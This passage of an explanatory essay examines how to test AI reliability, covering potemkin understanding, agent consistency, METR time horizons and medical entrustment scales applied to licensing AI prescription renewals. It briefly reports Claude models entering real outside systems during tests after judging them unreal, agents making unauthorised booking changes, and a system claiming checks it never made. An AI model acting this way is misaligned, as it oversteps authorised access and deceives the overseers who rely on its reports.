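$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f = f^*.$$

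In words, any person who gets the whole keystone right has understood the concept.

Suppose that people misunderstand drug interactions in only two ways. Some think herbal remedies can't cause them, and others think taking the two drugs at different times of day always prevents them. Two questions, one about each mistake, would then make a keystone. A model could answer both correctly and still miss every interaction in a record that uses brand names. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a case a potemkin, after the sham villages Prince Potemkin is said to have built.

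"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that keystones, small sets of questions used to test whether a person understands a concept, are valid tests for models if models can misunderstand the concept only in the ways people can. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the questions would only need to catch every mistake that models make. A short exam for models could therefore exist, but examiners would first have to learn how models go wrong, and that may change with every release.

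Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on other questions from the same source. The argument applies when an examiner uses that score to predict performance on a different kind of task.

### Defining and using 32 concepts

The main experiment used definitions as keystones. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had to define 12 literary techniques, 9 game theory concepts and 11 psychological biases. Their definitions were correct 94.2% of the time.

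The models then had to use the concepts by classifying examples as fitting a concept or not, generating examples that met extra constraints, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

For concepts that a model had defined correctly, the failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. Guessing gets half the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make 1 mean chance level. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 28% of the answers were wrong. The other two figures are ordinary error rates.

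The results also differ a lot between subjects. This table removes the doubling and averages the error rates of the seven models.

| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The 71% for game theory rests on one answer per model for each concept. Some of those failures may have had little to do with the concept, because answers also had to satisfy extra constraints. One of the listed constraints, which affects only one of the nine concepts, is impossible if taken literally. It asks for a symmetric game in which every payoff is different, but players in a symmetric game receive the same payoff when they choose the same action. The overall rate for editing also mostly reflects game theory, which accounted for 630 of the 791 edits.

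### Models marking their own work

A model that fails to apply a concept might have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, as the person with the 5-8-5 haiku does. To check this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five genuine and five false examples of each concept, then asked the same model, in a separate query, whether each example was genuine. A consistent mistake would produce no conflict between the two answers. The answers conflicted in about 11% of cases overall, ranging from under 2% for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to 32% for GPT-4o. (The published scores are again double these figures.)

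The researchers also developed an automated procedure that works for any subject. A model first answers a question from MMLU, a large benchmark of exam questions. If it answers correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them, and writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then grades all the answers without being told which ones were altered. On average, about 31% of the grades differed from what was expected, which the paper reports as a potemkin rate of 0.62.

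In one example, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly called them third cousins, and marked its own answer wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues describe 0.62 as a lower bound, because the procedure misses cases in which the model gives a wrong answer and then marks it right. But this assumes that every grading mistake reveals a misunderstanding. Someone who understands a concept can still overlook an error meant to be subtle, and a model told to add an error may fail to add one. This might be why o3-mini rarely contradicted itself about its own examples but gave the wrong grade about a third of the time in the automated procedure.

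### How well would people do?

The most obvious objection is that people also learn definitions they can't apply. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, makes this point, regrets that the researchers didn't give people the same tasks, and guesses that people would fail sometimes, but less often than the models. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* similarly notes that academic exams favour people who are good at exams. The LessWrong post also criticises the doubling, but overcorrects by halving the rates for generating and editing, which had not been doubled.

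A human comparison would be especially useful for the psychological biases. Three psychologists judged whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a given bias, and their majority view was used as the correct label. Whenever they split two to one, one expert disagreed with that label, so even an expert probably couldn't score 100%.

The formal definition also leaves no room for slips. One wrong answer is enough to make *f* different from *f*\*, so a tired professor who misreads one poem would fail to understand sonnets. Knowledge tracing avoids this problem by including a slip rate. Still, slips are an unlikely explanation for error rates of 28% to 40%. The researchers also tried longer keystones, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed these did only modestly better on further questions, although the standard was strict, since it seems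 to have required ten more right answers. (A model that is right 72% of the time manages ten in a row only about 4% of the time.)

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a correct definition was a poor guide to what these models could do. It is weaker evidence that people are different, because that claim rests on the researchers' judgement that no person who understood the concept would make such mistakes. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and there appears to be no published rerun on newer ones, so the failure rates shouldn't be applied to current systems.

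### Information that the model doesn't apply

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports a similar gap in small models. It used a benchmark of stories in which, for example, a shopper takes a tin of crisps to the till, unaware that the crisps are mouldy. A model might be asked whether she knows about the mould, and then whether she will pay or complain. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was right 99.4% of the time about what people in the stories knew or believed, but only 28.9% of the time about what they would do.

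Each question had two possible answers, so the model did worse than chance. It must have repeatedly made the same kind of mistake, perhaps by predicting what someone who knew all the facts would do. When the researchers reminded it of the person's mental state, its accuracy rose to 63.2%, so it already had much of what it needed but had failed to apply it. Similarly, the clinical model's internal activity distinguished hazards that its replies didn't mention.

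Fixing one weakness can make another worse. Giving Llama worked examples raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 66.0%, but its accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. A developer who adds an instruction such as "always ask about new medicines" would therefore have to retest the whole job, including the parts that already worked. Not every model is worse at applying mental states than at identifying them. On another benchmark, a small Qwen model did 7.3 percentage points better on questions that required applying them.

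### The same task five times

An AI agent is a system that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps, often with tools such as a web browser. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web and working with files. The other simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest.

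Each agent attempted every task five times. If it succeeds on task *t* in a share *p<sub>t</sub>* of the attempts, its consistency over *T* tasks is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2.$$

A task contributes 1 to the consistency score if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. Consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones didn't reliably do better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An overall reliability score, which combined consistency with other measures, rose moderately for customer service and hardly at all for GAIA, although accuracy improved substantially.

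Because consistent failure counts as consistency, the measure makes sense only alongside accuracy. An agent that fails every task scores a perfect 1, while one with a 90% chance of success on every task would score about 0.64 over many attempts. Consistency must also rise eventually as accuracy approaches 100%, because few failures remain. The results therefore show that reliability has lagged behind accuracy so far on two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, but not that better models will never be reliable.

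Other data suggest that whether a model succeeds depends more on the task than on luck. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if a task's length determined the chance of success and every run were independent.

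An exam designer learns much less from ten runs of one case than from one run of each of ten cases, because the repeats mostly give the same result. A popular safeguard is to run a system several times and send the case to a person if the answers differ. This can catch occasional errors but not the ones the system makes every time.

How much consistency a system needs depends on who acts on its output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before testing begins and reporting each measure separately instead of combining them into one score. That would stop a developer from offsetting poor consistency with high accuracy.

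### New wordings and irrelevant details

Rabanser and colleagues also gave the agents five paraphrases of each task. Most agents performed well when tools failed or the data format changed, but some did much worse when only the wording changed. The latest models were generally a little better than earlier ones.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with the share of cases in which a model succeeds on all ten similar versions of a prompt. On instructions about word count, GPT-5 dropped from 96% to 88%, while Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, dropped from 83.1% to 40%. If each version had the same independent chance of success, the scores would have fallen to about 66% and 16%. So the failures tend to cluster on the same prompts, and GPT-5 handles most prompts correctly however they are worded.

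Replacing familiar words can hurt accuracy more. *Caliper* (2026) reports that replacing the nouns in two benchmarks about cause and effect lowered the average score of nine leading models by 29.6 points on one and 18.0 on the other. Part of this loss may be reasonable, because nouns carry information. A person can predict that a glass will break if it falls on a stone floor, but not whether a "blicket" will. A drop in accuracy is a clear sign of weakness only if the question still contains everything needed to answer it.

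Adding an irrelevant detail avoids this problem because it removes nothing from the question. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models took a graduate economics exam with and without a red herring in the questions. The red herring lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, and by about 21 points on problems that a model otherwise solved at least half the time. Accuracy fell most on the problems the models had rated as easy.

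A prescription renewal request might include a long, irrelevant story about a holiday and a short but important mention of an antifungal. An examiner can test how a system handles such details by adding and removing them in otherwise identical requests.

### Easy questions and hard ones

A supervisor who gives a model only the easy cases and keeps the hard ones for people may still see errors in the easy ones. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested several families of language models. The models succeeded more often on tasks that people find easy, but they made errors at every level of difficulty. Larger models that had been trained to follow instructions also declined fewer questions, and some of the answers they gave instead were wrong.

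Those models are now old, but the economics exam shows that choosing the easy cases can still be difficult. The models in that study could identify the hardest problems, but for the rest, their difficulty ratings barely tracked how often they succeeded. A system that used such ratings to decide which cases to send to a doctor would keep many it would get wrong.

Findings like these make it unlikely that one order of difficulty fits every task. Guttman's test for a cumulative order requires that a system which passes a harder level also passes the easier ones. A model that can define a concept but can't use it fits such an order if using the concept is the higher level. Classifying and generating examples are harder to place, because which one is more difficult seems to depend on the subject. All seven models in the potemkin study made more mistakes classifying examples of psychological biases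 than generating them, and the reverse was true for game theory, though for Claude the difference there was tiny.

Whichever of the two tasks is put first, the order is wrong for one of the subjects. Peter West and colleagues had argued in 2023 that models could outdo people at producing text and images while trailing them at answering questions about such material. The results for psychological biases fit this pattern and the results for game theory don't, so it seems to depend on the subject and on how hard each test is. (These are average error rates, and a proper Guttman analysis would compare each model's answers concept by concept.)

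A small experiment suggests one way that a model can succeed at a higher level without fully mastering a lower one. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), a network learned to predict the next in a series of boards of records, which required a sum from the current board and information carried over from earlier ones. As it learned, its ability to compute the sums developed unevenly, and this explained part of the unevenness in its predictions. A much larger model might likewise learn a prerequisite only where its training rewarded it, although an artificial task can't show how often this happens.

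Within one kind of task, difficulty is more orderly. *RELIC* (2025) tested whether models could tell if strings of words followed the rules of an invented language. The same sets of rules and the same strings were hard for most models, except for two small versions of GPT-4.1. Nguyen and Fithian find that one difficulty score per software task and one ability score per model predict success reasonably well, but they assume that one dimension is enough and don't test it against several. Even if tasks rank in much the same order of difficulty for most models, there can be exceptions, and a licensing board that tests only the hardest level would miss them.

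### Proofs and time horizons

As of December 2026, AI models have proved famous conjectures that had long been open, but a model that fails on most attempts can still achieve this. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, and a computer can recognise a correct proof, then 500 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. The 495 or so failed attempts harm nobody. A system that sends prescriptions to a pharmacy gets only one attempt per patient, and no computer can confirm that its decision is right.

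METR measures how long a task a model can complete. It records how long human experts take over each task, then estimates the length at which the model succeeds a given share of the time. In Nguyen and Fithian's notation, if *p<sub>j</sub>*(*t*) is model *j*'s chance of success on tasks that take a person time *t*, its time horizon for a success rate *q* is

$$\text{th}_q = p_j^{-1}(q).$$

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, reports that public models reach a headline horizon of up to 27 hours, at a *q* of 50%, on new tasks with checkable answers. It also reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

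A horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that a model is dependable on tasks of 27 hours, or even on much shorter ones. METR estimates horizons by fitting a curve in which the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. Suppose, for illustration, that halving the length of a task doubles the odds. With a 50% horizon of *h*, the chance of success is then

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+t/h}.$$

| Required success rate | Longest task, if *h* is 27 hours |
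|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 6 hours 45 minutes |
| 99% | 16 minutes |
| 99.95% | 49 seconds |

The bottom row uses the renewal example's standard of one error in 2,000. The exact values depend on the assumed curve, which is least trustworthy for short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally difficult for the models, so shortening a task within that range may not make success more likely. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

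The estimates of 50% horizons are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated them after allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed of progress is therefore better established than the length of task that any one model can complete.

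METR's tasks also skew towards work that a computer can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests that called for more judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but a model's time horizon on software tasks is weak evidence of how well it judges an ambiguous message from a patient.

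### Will better models be less uneven?

There is decent evidence for the optimistic view that models are uneven mostly because they aren't good enough yet. GPT-5's performance fell far less than Qwen3-32B's when prompts changed. Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest agents broke rules, such as by making unauthorised changes to a booking, much less often than earlier ones. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% horizon. If the horizon in the bottom row of the table also doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from 49 seconds to ten minutes in a little over a year.

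*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a reason to expect unevenness to persist. In this economic model, an AI system knows the answers at certain points and has to interpolate between them, like a bridge on pylons that sags more on its longer spans. If the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, their average length is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average span length over the walk is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. An evaluation that weights every span equally therefore makes the system look safer than its users will find it.

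Doubling the number of pylons turns the spans into 1 metre and 4 metres. The long spans are still four times as long as the short ones and still take up 80% of the walk. Gans concludes that larger models can be better on average and still be just as uneven.

That is right about relative unevenness, but a licensing board cares about spans that are too long to be safe. In the full version of the model, the pylons stand at random. If *m* is the average span and *g* is the longest safe one, the share of the walk on unsafe spans is

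$$\left(1+\frac{g}{m}\right)e^{-g/m}.$$

When the longest safe span is twice the average, 41% of the walk is unsafe. This falls to 9% with twice as many pylons and to about 0.05% with five times as many. So even on Gans's assumptions, enough scaling would make dangerous gaps rare. Scaling would help less if it mostly added knowledge where the system already has plenty, as it may when training data covers common drugs much better than rare ones.

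Knowing where the remaining errors are would help a great deal. In the earlier renewal example, halving the system's errors would save $20,000, whereas sending the 100 patients with a new drug to a doctor would save $39,500, even if the system's own answers didn't improve. Gans likewise distinguishes a user who knows only the system's average quality from one who can see how reliable it is on the task at hand, and shows that the second user can benefit from a system that the first would be right to reject.

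A falling error rate doesn't guarantee that errors become easier to predict. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents how confident they were after each task. They measured both calibration and discrimination, which is whether an agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that is right nine times in ten and always reports 90% confidence has perfect calibration, but its confidence doesn't help a supervisor find the errors. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved in customer service, but it didn't improve much on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models.

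Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that larger models have more trouble detecting their own errors. The study compares each model's word-by-word predictions with those of a stronger model and separates out the part of the error that the model's own uncertainty can't reveal. This part grew from 31% to 49% of the total error as model size increased from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The leading models are far larger, so the trend may not continue at their scale. The total error could also have fallen even as this share of it grew.

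The strongest models also show signs of progress. For example, when Gemini 4 Argon couldn't answer a factual question correctly, it seldom gave a wrong answer. It is less clear whether this carries over to longer work. On GAIA's multi-step tasks, an agent can make a mistake partway through and still report high confidence at the end.

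## How medical schools decide when to trust a trainee

The potemkin study assumes that a few well-chosen questions can show whether a person understands a concept. Medical school examiners used to believe, similarly, that a student who diagnosed one case well was a good problem-solver and would probably diagnose the next one well too. Research in the 1970s showed that this was mostly wrong. Medical schools have since changed how they test trainees and how they decide what trainees may do alone.

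### Doctors are uneven too

In the early 1970s, researchers at Michigan State University and McMaster University watched experienced doctors and students diagnose patients played by actors. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) recounts that the doctors and students worked in much the same way, thinking of several possible diagnoses within minutes and then looking for evidence for or against each, but the experienced doctors' early ideas were better. Success on one case was a poor guide to success on another, with correlations typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Arthur Elstein, of the Michigan group, called this content specificity, and many researchers now call it case specificity.

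Suppose half of all students pass each of two cases, and the results correlate at 0.2. Then 60% of the students who pass the first case will pass the second, compared with 40% of those who fail the first. A supervisor who watches a student deal with chest pain therefore learns only a little about how that student would deal with jaundice.

Elstein's explanation was that diagnosis depends on specific knowledge, which a doctor may have for chest pain and lack for jaundice. This can't be the whole explanation, because performance is inconsistent even between problems with the same diagnosis, as *Clinical Reasoning* notes. In 1985, Geoffrey Norman and others had trainee doctors see the same case played by two different actors. Getting the diagnosis right with one actor was barely related to getting it right with the other. In an experiment described in *The importance of theory and method*, doctors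 reasoned worse about a case of angina when the researchers added complicating circumstances, but there was no significant difference for a case of diabetes.

*Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* quotes Christine McGuire's 1985 complaint that some examiners were still pursuing "that chimera", a general problem-solving skill. Later work suggests that she was a little too harsh. When Karen Mattick and colleagues analysed a clinical exam in 2008, skills that carried over between cases accounted for 13–16% of the variation in scores, and content-specific factors for 43–54%.

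Understanding how a disease works seems to help with hard cases, though it doesn't remove the problem. Norman reports that experts mention less basic science than novices when they explain an ordinary diagnosis. On very difficult kidney cases, however, kidney specialists used far more of it than novices and were much more successful. In another experiment, people who had learned the mechanism behind a disease were still good at diagnosing it after a delay, while those who had only memorised its features got worse within a week. Better retention probably matters less for an AI model, whose weights don't change between updates.

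### Cases, questions or occasions?

Examiners also disagreed about whether differences between cases explained students' uneven scores. A student might do badly on every question about a case, which shows trouble with that case, or might get the diagnosis right and the treatment wrong. In *How specific is case specificity?*, Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006) used three Canadian exams taken by 6,342 graduating medical students to distinguish these possibilities. Each exam had about 35 written cases with questions on the key decisions. About 80% of the error variance (the variation in scores that doesn't reflect overall differences between students) came from questions within cases. *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students* reports a similar pattern from Korea, where cases accounted for no more than about 2% of the variance.

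Scores may also vary with the occasion. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, which concerns school science tests, points out that pupils usually do each task only once, so nobody can tell whether a pupil is weak at that task or was having a bad day. The observer can also affect the score. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) gives the example of a test on operating and maintaining a revolver, where a person's score may depend on the tasks, the day, the test station and who is watching.

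Examiners can measure how much performance varies between occasions much more easily for an AI system than for a trainee, because they can give the system the same case many times without it remembering earlier attempts. METR's repeated runs suggest that a model's performance depends more on the task than on the occasion.

### How many cases are enough?

Medical schools responded to case specificity by using more cases. In the 1970s, Ronald Harden and colleagues in Dundee developed the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Students move round a series of stations, and at each one an examiner scores them on a short task, such as taking a history from an actor.

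The Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of stations an exam needs. If scores on any two cases correlate at *r*, the reliability of the average score over *k* cases is

$$R = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{R(1-r)}{r(1-R)}.$$

Reliability here is the correlation we would expect between students' scores on two exams of the same length with different cases. Examiners often want at least 0.8. If *r*, the correlation between scores on two single cases, is 0.2, they need (0.8 × 0.8)/(0.2 × 0.2) = 16 cases.

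| Correlation between two cases | Cases for a reliability of 0.8 | Cases for a reliability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 81 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 |

Many real exams fall short. According to *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills*, most reliability figures for OSCEs are between 0.5 and 0.6. One exam for trainee surgeons needed 38 stations and three hours to get above 0.8, which left about four and a half minutes per station. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of measurement properties* found that station exams in physical therapy averaged 0.55 on a related measure of consistency between stations.

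If most of the error comes from questions within cases, it might seem better to ask more questions about fewer cases. The figures from Norman and colleagues show why this is usually a mistake. With *C* cases and *Q* questions on each, the error variance of a student's average score is roughly

$$\frac{0.0195}{C} + \frac{0.1106}{CQ}.$$

The first number is the variance for cases and the second is for questions. Sixty questions on 60 cases give an error variance of 0.0022. Two questions on each of 30 cases give 0.0025, and six questions on each of 10 cases give 0.0038. For a fixed number of questions, more cases always reduce the error variance. But each new case takes time to read, so when time is fixed, two or three questions per case work best. The choice made little difference in the Canadian exams, where estimated reliability ranged from 0.54 to 0.58.

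### Ranking is not passing

Examiners can't tell whom to pass from a reliability of 0.8. If ten AI systems had error rates from 2% to 20%, an exam could rank them correctly every time and so have excellent reliability, though none of them would be near the bar of one error in 2,000. Reliability also depends on how much the candidates differ. An exam for ten equally safe systems would have a reliability of about zero, even if it showed accurately that all ten should pass, because there would be no real differences between them.

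Even a reliable exam can pass or fail the wrong students near the pass mark. If students' scores have a standard deviation of 8 points and the reliability is 0.8, the typical error in one student's score is 8 × √0.2, or about 3.6 points. With a pass mark of 70, a student whose true level is 68 then has about a 29% chance of passing.

Medical exams often set their pass mark with the Angoff method, in which a panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass. For each question, the experts estimate the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. Adding up their average estimates for each question gives the pass mark. If the averages for four questions are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the pass mark is 2.8 out of 4, or 70%.

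This method gives examiners a reason for the pass mark, but the reason is based more on difficulty than on harm. If the experts think that only half of borderline candidates would notice a deadly drug interaction, that question lowers the pass mark. A candidate can also get it wrong and make up the marks on other questions. The method works tolerably well for people because the experts know what borderline students are like and other checks follow the exam. Nobody has comparable experience of a borderline AI system, which might know every rare interaction yet misread the patient's list of medicines.

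### From knowing to doing

Another problem is that taking an exam, however long, isn't the same as doing the job. In 1990, the medical educator George Miller arranged methods of assessment in a pyramid with four levels. At the bottom, a student *knows* that simvastatin and posaconazole interact. Above that, the student *knows how* to deal with the interaction in a written case. Next, the student *shows how* by catching it while an examiner watches. At the top, the student *does* it at work, when the clinic is busy and nobody has mentioned drug interactions.

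The evidence on whether "shows how" predicts "does" is mixed. *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations Provide Valid Clinical Skills Assessment in Emergency Medicine* compared 239 students' scores in a five-station exam with ratings of their emergency department shifts. The correlation was 0.40, which is respectable for such a short exam. But *Assessing clinical communication skills in physicians* found no significant correlation between doctors' communication scores in a station exam and in practice. Different ratings of the doctors' communication at work did correlate with each other, which is some reason to assess people where they work.

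Most medical schools and training programmes that take this approach now use entrustable professional activities, an idea the Dutch educator Olle ten Cate introduced in 2005. These are units of professional practice, the tasks and responsibilities that make up a clinician's daily work (ten Cate, 2017). General qualities such as communication and professionalism still matter, but mainly because the tasks depend on them. An activity might be "review and renew repeat prescriptions", whereas "understands pharmacology" would not qualify because it isn't a task that a supervisor can assign to a trainee.

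The grade is a level of supervision. The usual scale has five levels, and the last column of the table below gives a possible equivalent for an AI system.

| Level | What the trainee may do | A prescription renewal system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observe | Makes recommendations that nobody acts on |
| 2 | Act with a supervisor in the room | Prepares renewals, and a doctor approves each one |
| 3 | Act with a supervisor quickly available | Sends renewals, and a doctor is on call and reviews them soon afterwards |
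| 4 | Act without supervision | Sends renewals, with occasional audits |
| 5 | Supervise others | Checks renewals that other systems prepare |

A trainee can be at level 4 for renewing prescriptions and level 2 for starting new ones. Rating each task separately avoids much of the trouble with Bloom's taxonomy, because nobody has to assume that a trainee who can do one task can also do another. Ten Cate and Taylor (2020) add that a full description of an activity can limit what someone may do, much as a licence does.

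### How good are entrustment decisions?

Supervisors informally decide every day whether to trust a trainee, but Cianciolo, Maaz and colleagues say in *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* that little is known about how they do so. Formal decisions are supposed to draw on more evidence. *Entrustment as Assessment* recommends combining short observations, feedback from several people, and tests of knowledge and skill before making a high-stakes decision.

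Reliable workplace ratings require several observations by different assessors. In a mini-CEX, a supervisor watches and scores a trainee with a real patient. *Framework for an effective assessment* cites a study in which a reliable result required about nine encounters, each with a different assessor, or four encounters with two assessors at each. For practical procedures, another study recommended at least three assessors who each watch two procedures. If "reliable" means a reliability coefficient of 0.8, the scores from any two of the nine encounters correlate at only about 0.3. Assessing trainees on the ward instead of in an exam therefore doesn't remove case specificity, and it adds differences between assessors.

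These figures measure agreement between ratings, and assessors could agree about a trainee and all be wrong, perhaps because the trainee is confident and pleasant. Nine observations also reveal very little about rare errors. If a trainee makes no serious mistake in nine encounters, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 28% on their rate of serious mistakes, so no sensible hospital would let them work alone on that evidence by itself.

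### Trust beyond ability

Hospitals let trainees work alone after fairly few formal observations, so they must also be relying on the trainee's years of training, a good deal of informal contact, and the supervisor's opinion of the trainee's character. *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision* (2020) lists five qualities to consider: agency, reliability, integrity, capability and humility. Only capability is about whether the trainee can do the task. Humility includes knowing one's limits and asking for help, and integrity includes telling the truth about what one did.

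These qualities directly affect safety. In the earlier example, 100 patients have just started a new drug, a doctor's review costs $5 and an error costs $10,000. Trainee A would get 4% of these cases wrong but asks for help with 95 of them, while trainee B would get only 2% wrong but never asks. A handles five cases alone and, if A's requests for help are unrelated to which cases A would get wrong, makes 0.2 errors on average, for a total cost of $2,475. B makes two errors, which cost $20,000, so A is much safer despite being less able.

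Honesty matters most at level 3 and above, because the supervisor no longer sees everything. If a trainee writes "interactions checked" without checking, the record looks the same as if they had checked. The supervisor also assumes the trainee will behave much the same when nobody is watching, or when the trainee thinks a case is only an exercise. That assumption can fail for AI models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests after discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. A test that measured only ability would have counted the break-ins as successes.

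### Entrusting tasks to AI

Several groups have proposed extending entrustment to AI. Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, propose judging a tool on ability, integrity and benevolence. They focus on tools for medical education, such as software that screens medical school applications, but the same criteria could apply to prescription renewals. Ability would cover the error rate on new cases. A board could test integrity, which they define as transparency and honesty, by comparing what the system reports having checked with a log of what it actually checked. It could test benevolence, meaning alignment with ethical principles, by measuring whether the system renews a drug more readily when the system's developer earns money from the sale.

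*AI, Automation Bias, and Social Accountability in Medical Education* quotes Gin and colleagues as saying that entrustment also depends on the context, the user's accountability and the relationship between the AI, its developers and its users. So the same model might deserve more trust in a clinic that reviews its referrals promptly than in one that lets them pile up.

*Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into six levels, ranked by how much damage an unreviewed error could do. Level 1 is clerical help, and level 5 is support for serious decisions about students, such as identifying those who may be struggling. Level 0 is for jobs AI shouldn't do at all, including grading students without review. Unlike the scale for trainees, this one has no level that lets AI work independently. *SCALES-AI* proposes a similar rating of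 AI tools for teaching emergency medicine.

For patient care, *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes starting a system on monitoring and raising alerts, then letting it make recommendations that people review, and finally letting it take limited actions under continued supervision. The system would earn each step through evidence of stable performance and the results of earlier reviews. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical benchmarks by what a system may do, from providing information (L0) to acting as a supervised agent (L3), so that the evidence matches the permission. The same level number can mean different things in different schemes. "Level 3" means a coach for students in Patil and colleagues' scheme but limited direct action in Zabolotnii and colleagues',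 so a licence should describe the task and the supervision in words.

Two proposals would take AI systems through the stages of a doctor's career. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Eric Bressman and colleagues suggested in 2025 that AI systems take national board exams and then complete a supervised "residency". A board could later suspend a system's licence or require changes to the system. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made a similar proposal in 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI that a system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. After that, it would receive a licence for a defined job in that setting, renewable every year or two.

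A pass mark set at the median shows how a system compares with new doctors on an exam, but not how often it would harm a patient. The supervised period is more valuable, provided it includes enough patients to reveal the errors that matter. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, also combines licence classes with levels of autonomy. But it would require a two-thirds board vote for any rule restricting what AI may do. That puts the burden of proof on those who want more caution, which is hard to justify while evidence about these systems is scarce.

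All of these are proposals, and the evidence for the general approach comes mainly from training people. Utah's staged permission for AI prescription renewals is closer to a practical trial. It is also unclear how far evidence from one setting applies to another. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues, 2026) describes clinical AI's competence along eight dimensions, including the patient's condition, the care setting and the task. The paper argues that these dimensions produce billions of combinations, and that success in one is very little evidence of success in another.

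This seems too strong, and taken literally it would make licensing impossible, because nobody can test billions of combinations. They cite research on AI in radiology in which fewer than 6% of models kept their original performance when tested elsewhere, but the average drop in AUROC was only 8%. Case specificity suggests a more moderate conclusion. Correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 are low but positive, which is why testing a broad sample of cases works at all.

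The comparison with trainees also has limits. Patil and colleagues point out that an AI system, unlike a trainee, does not learn from a supervisor's corrections, is not morally accountable for the results, and may get worse without warning when its developer updates it. A trainee who has reached level 4 normally stays there, but an updated system should go back to closer supervision until new evidence shows that it can do the job at least as safely as before.

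## Utah's staged permission for AI prescription renewals

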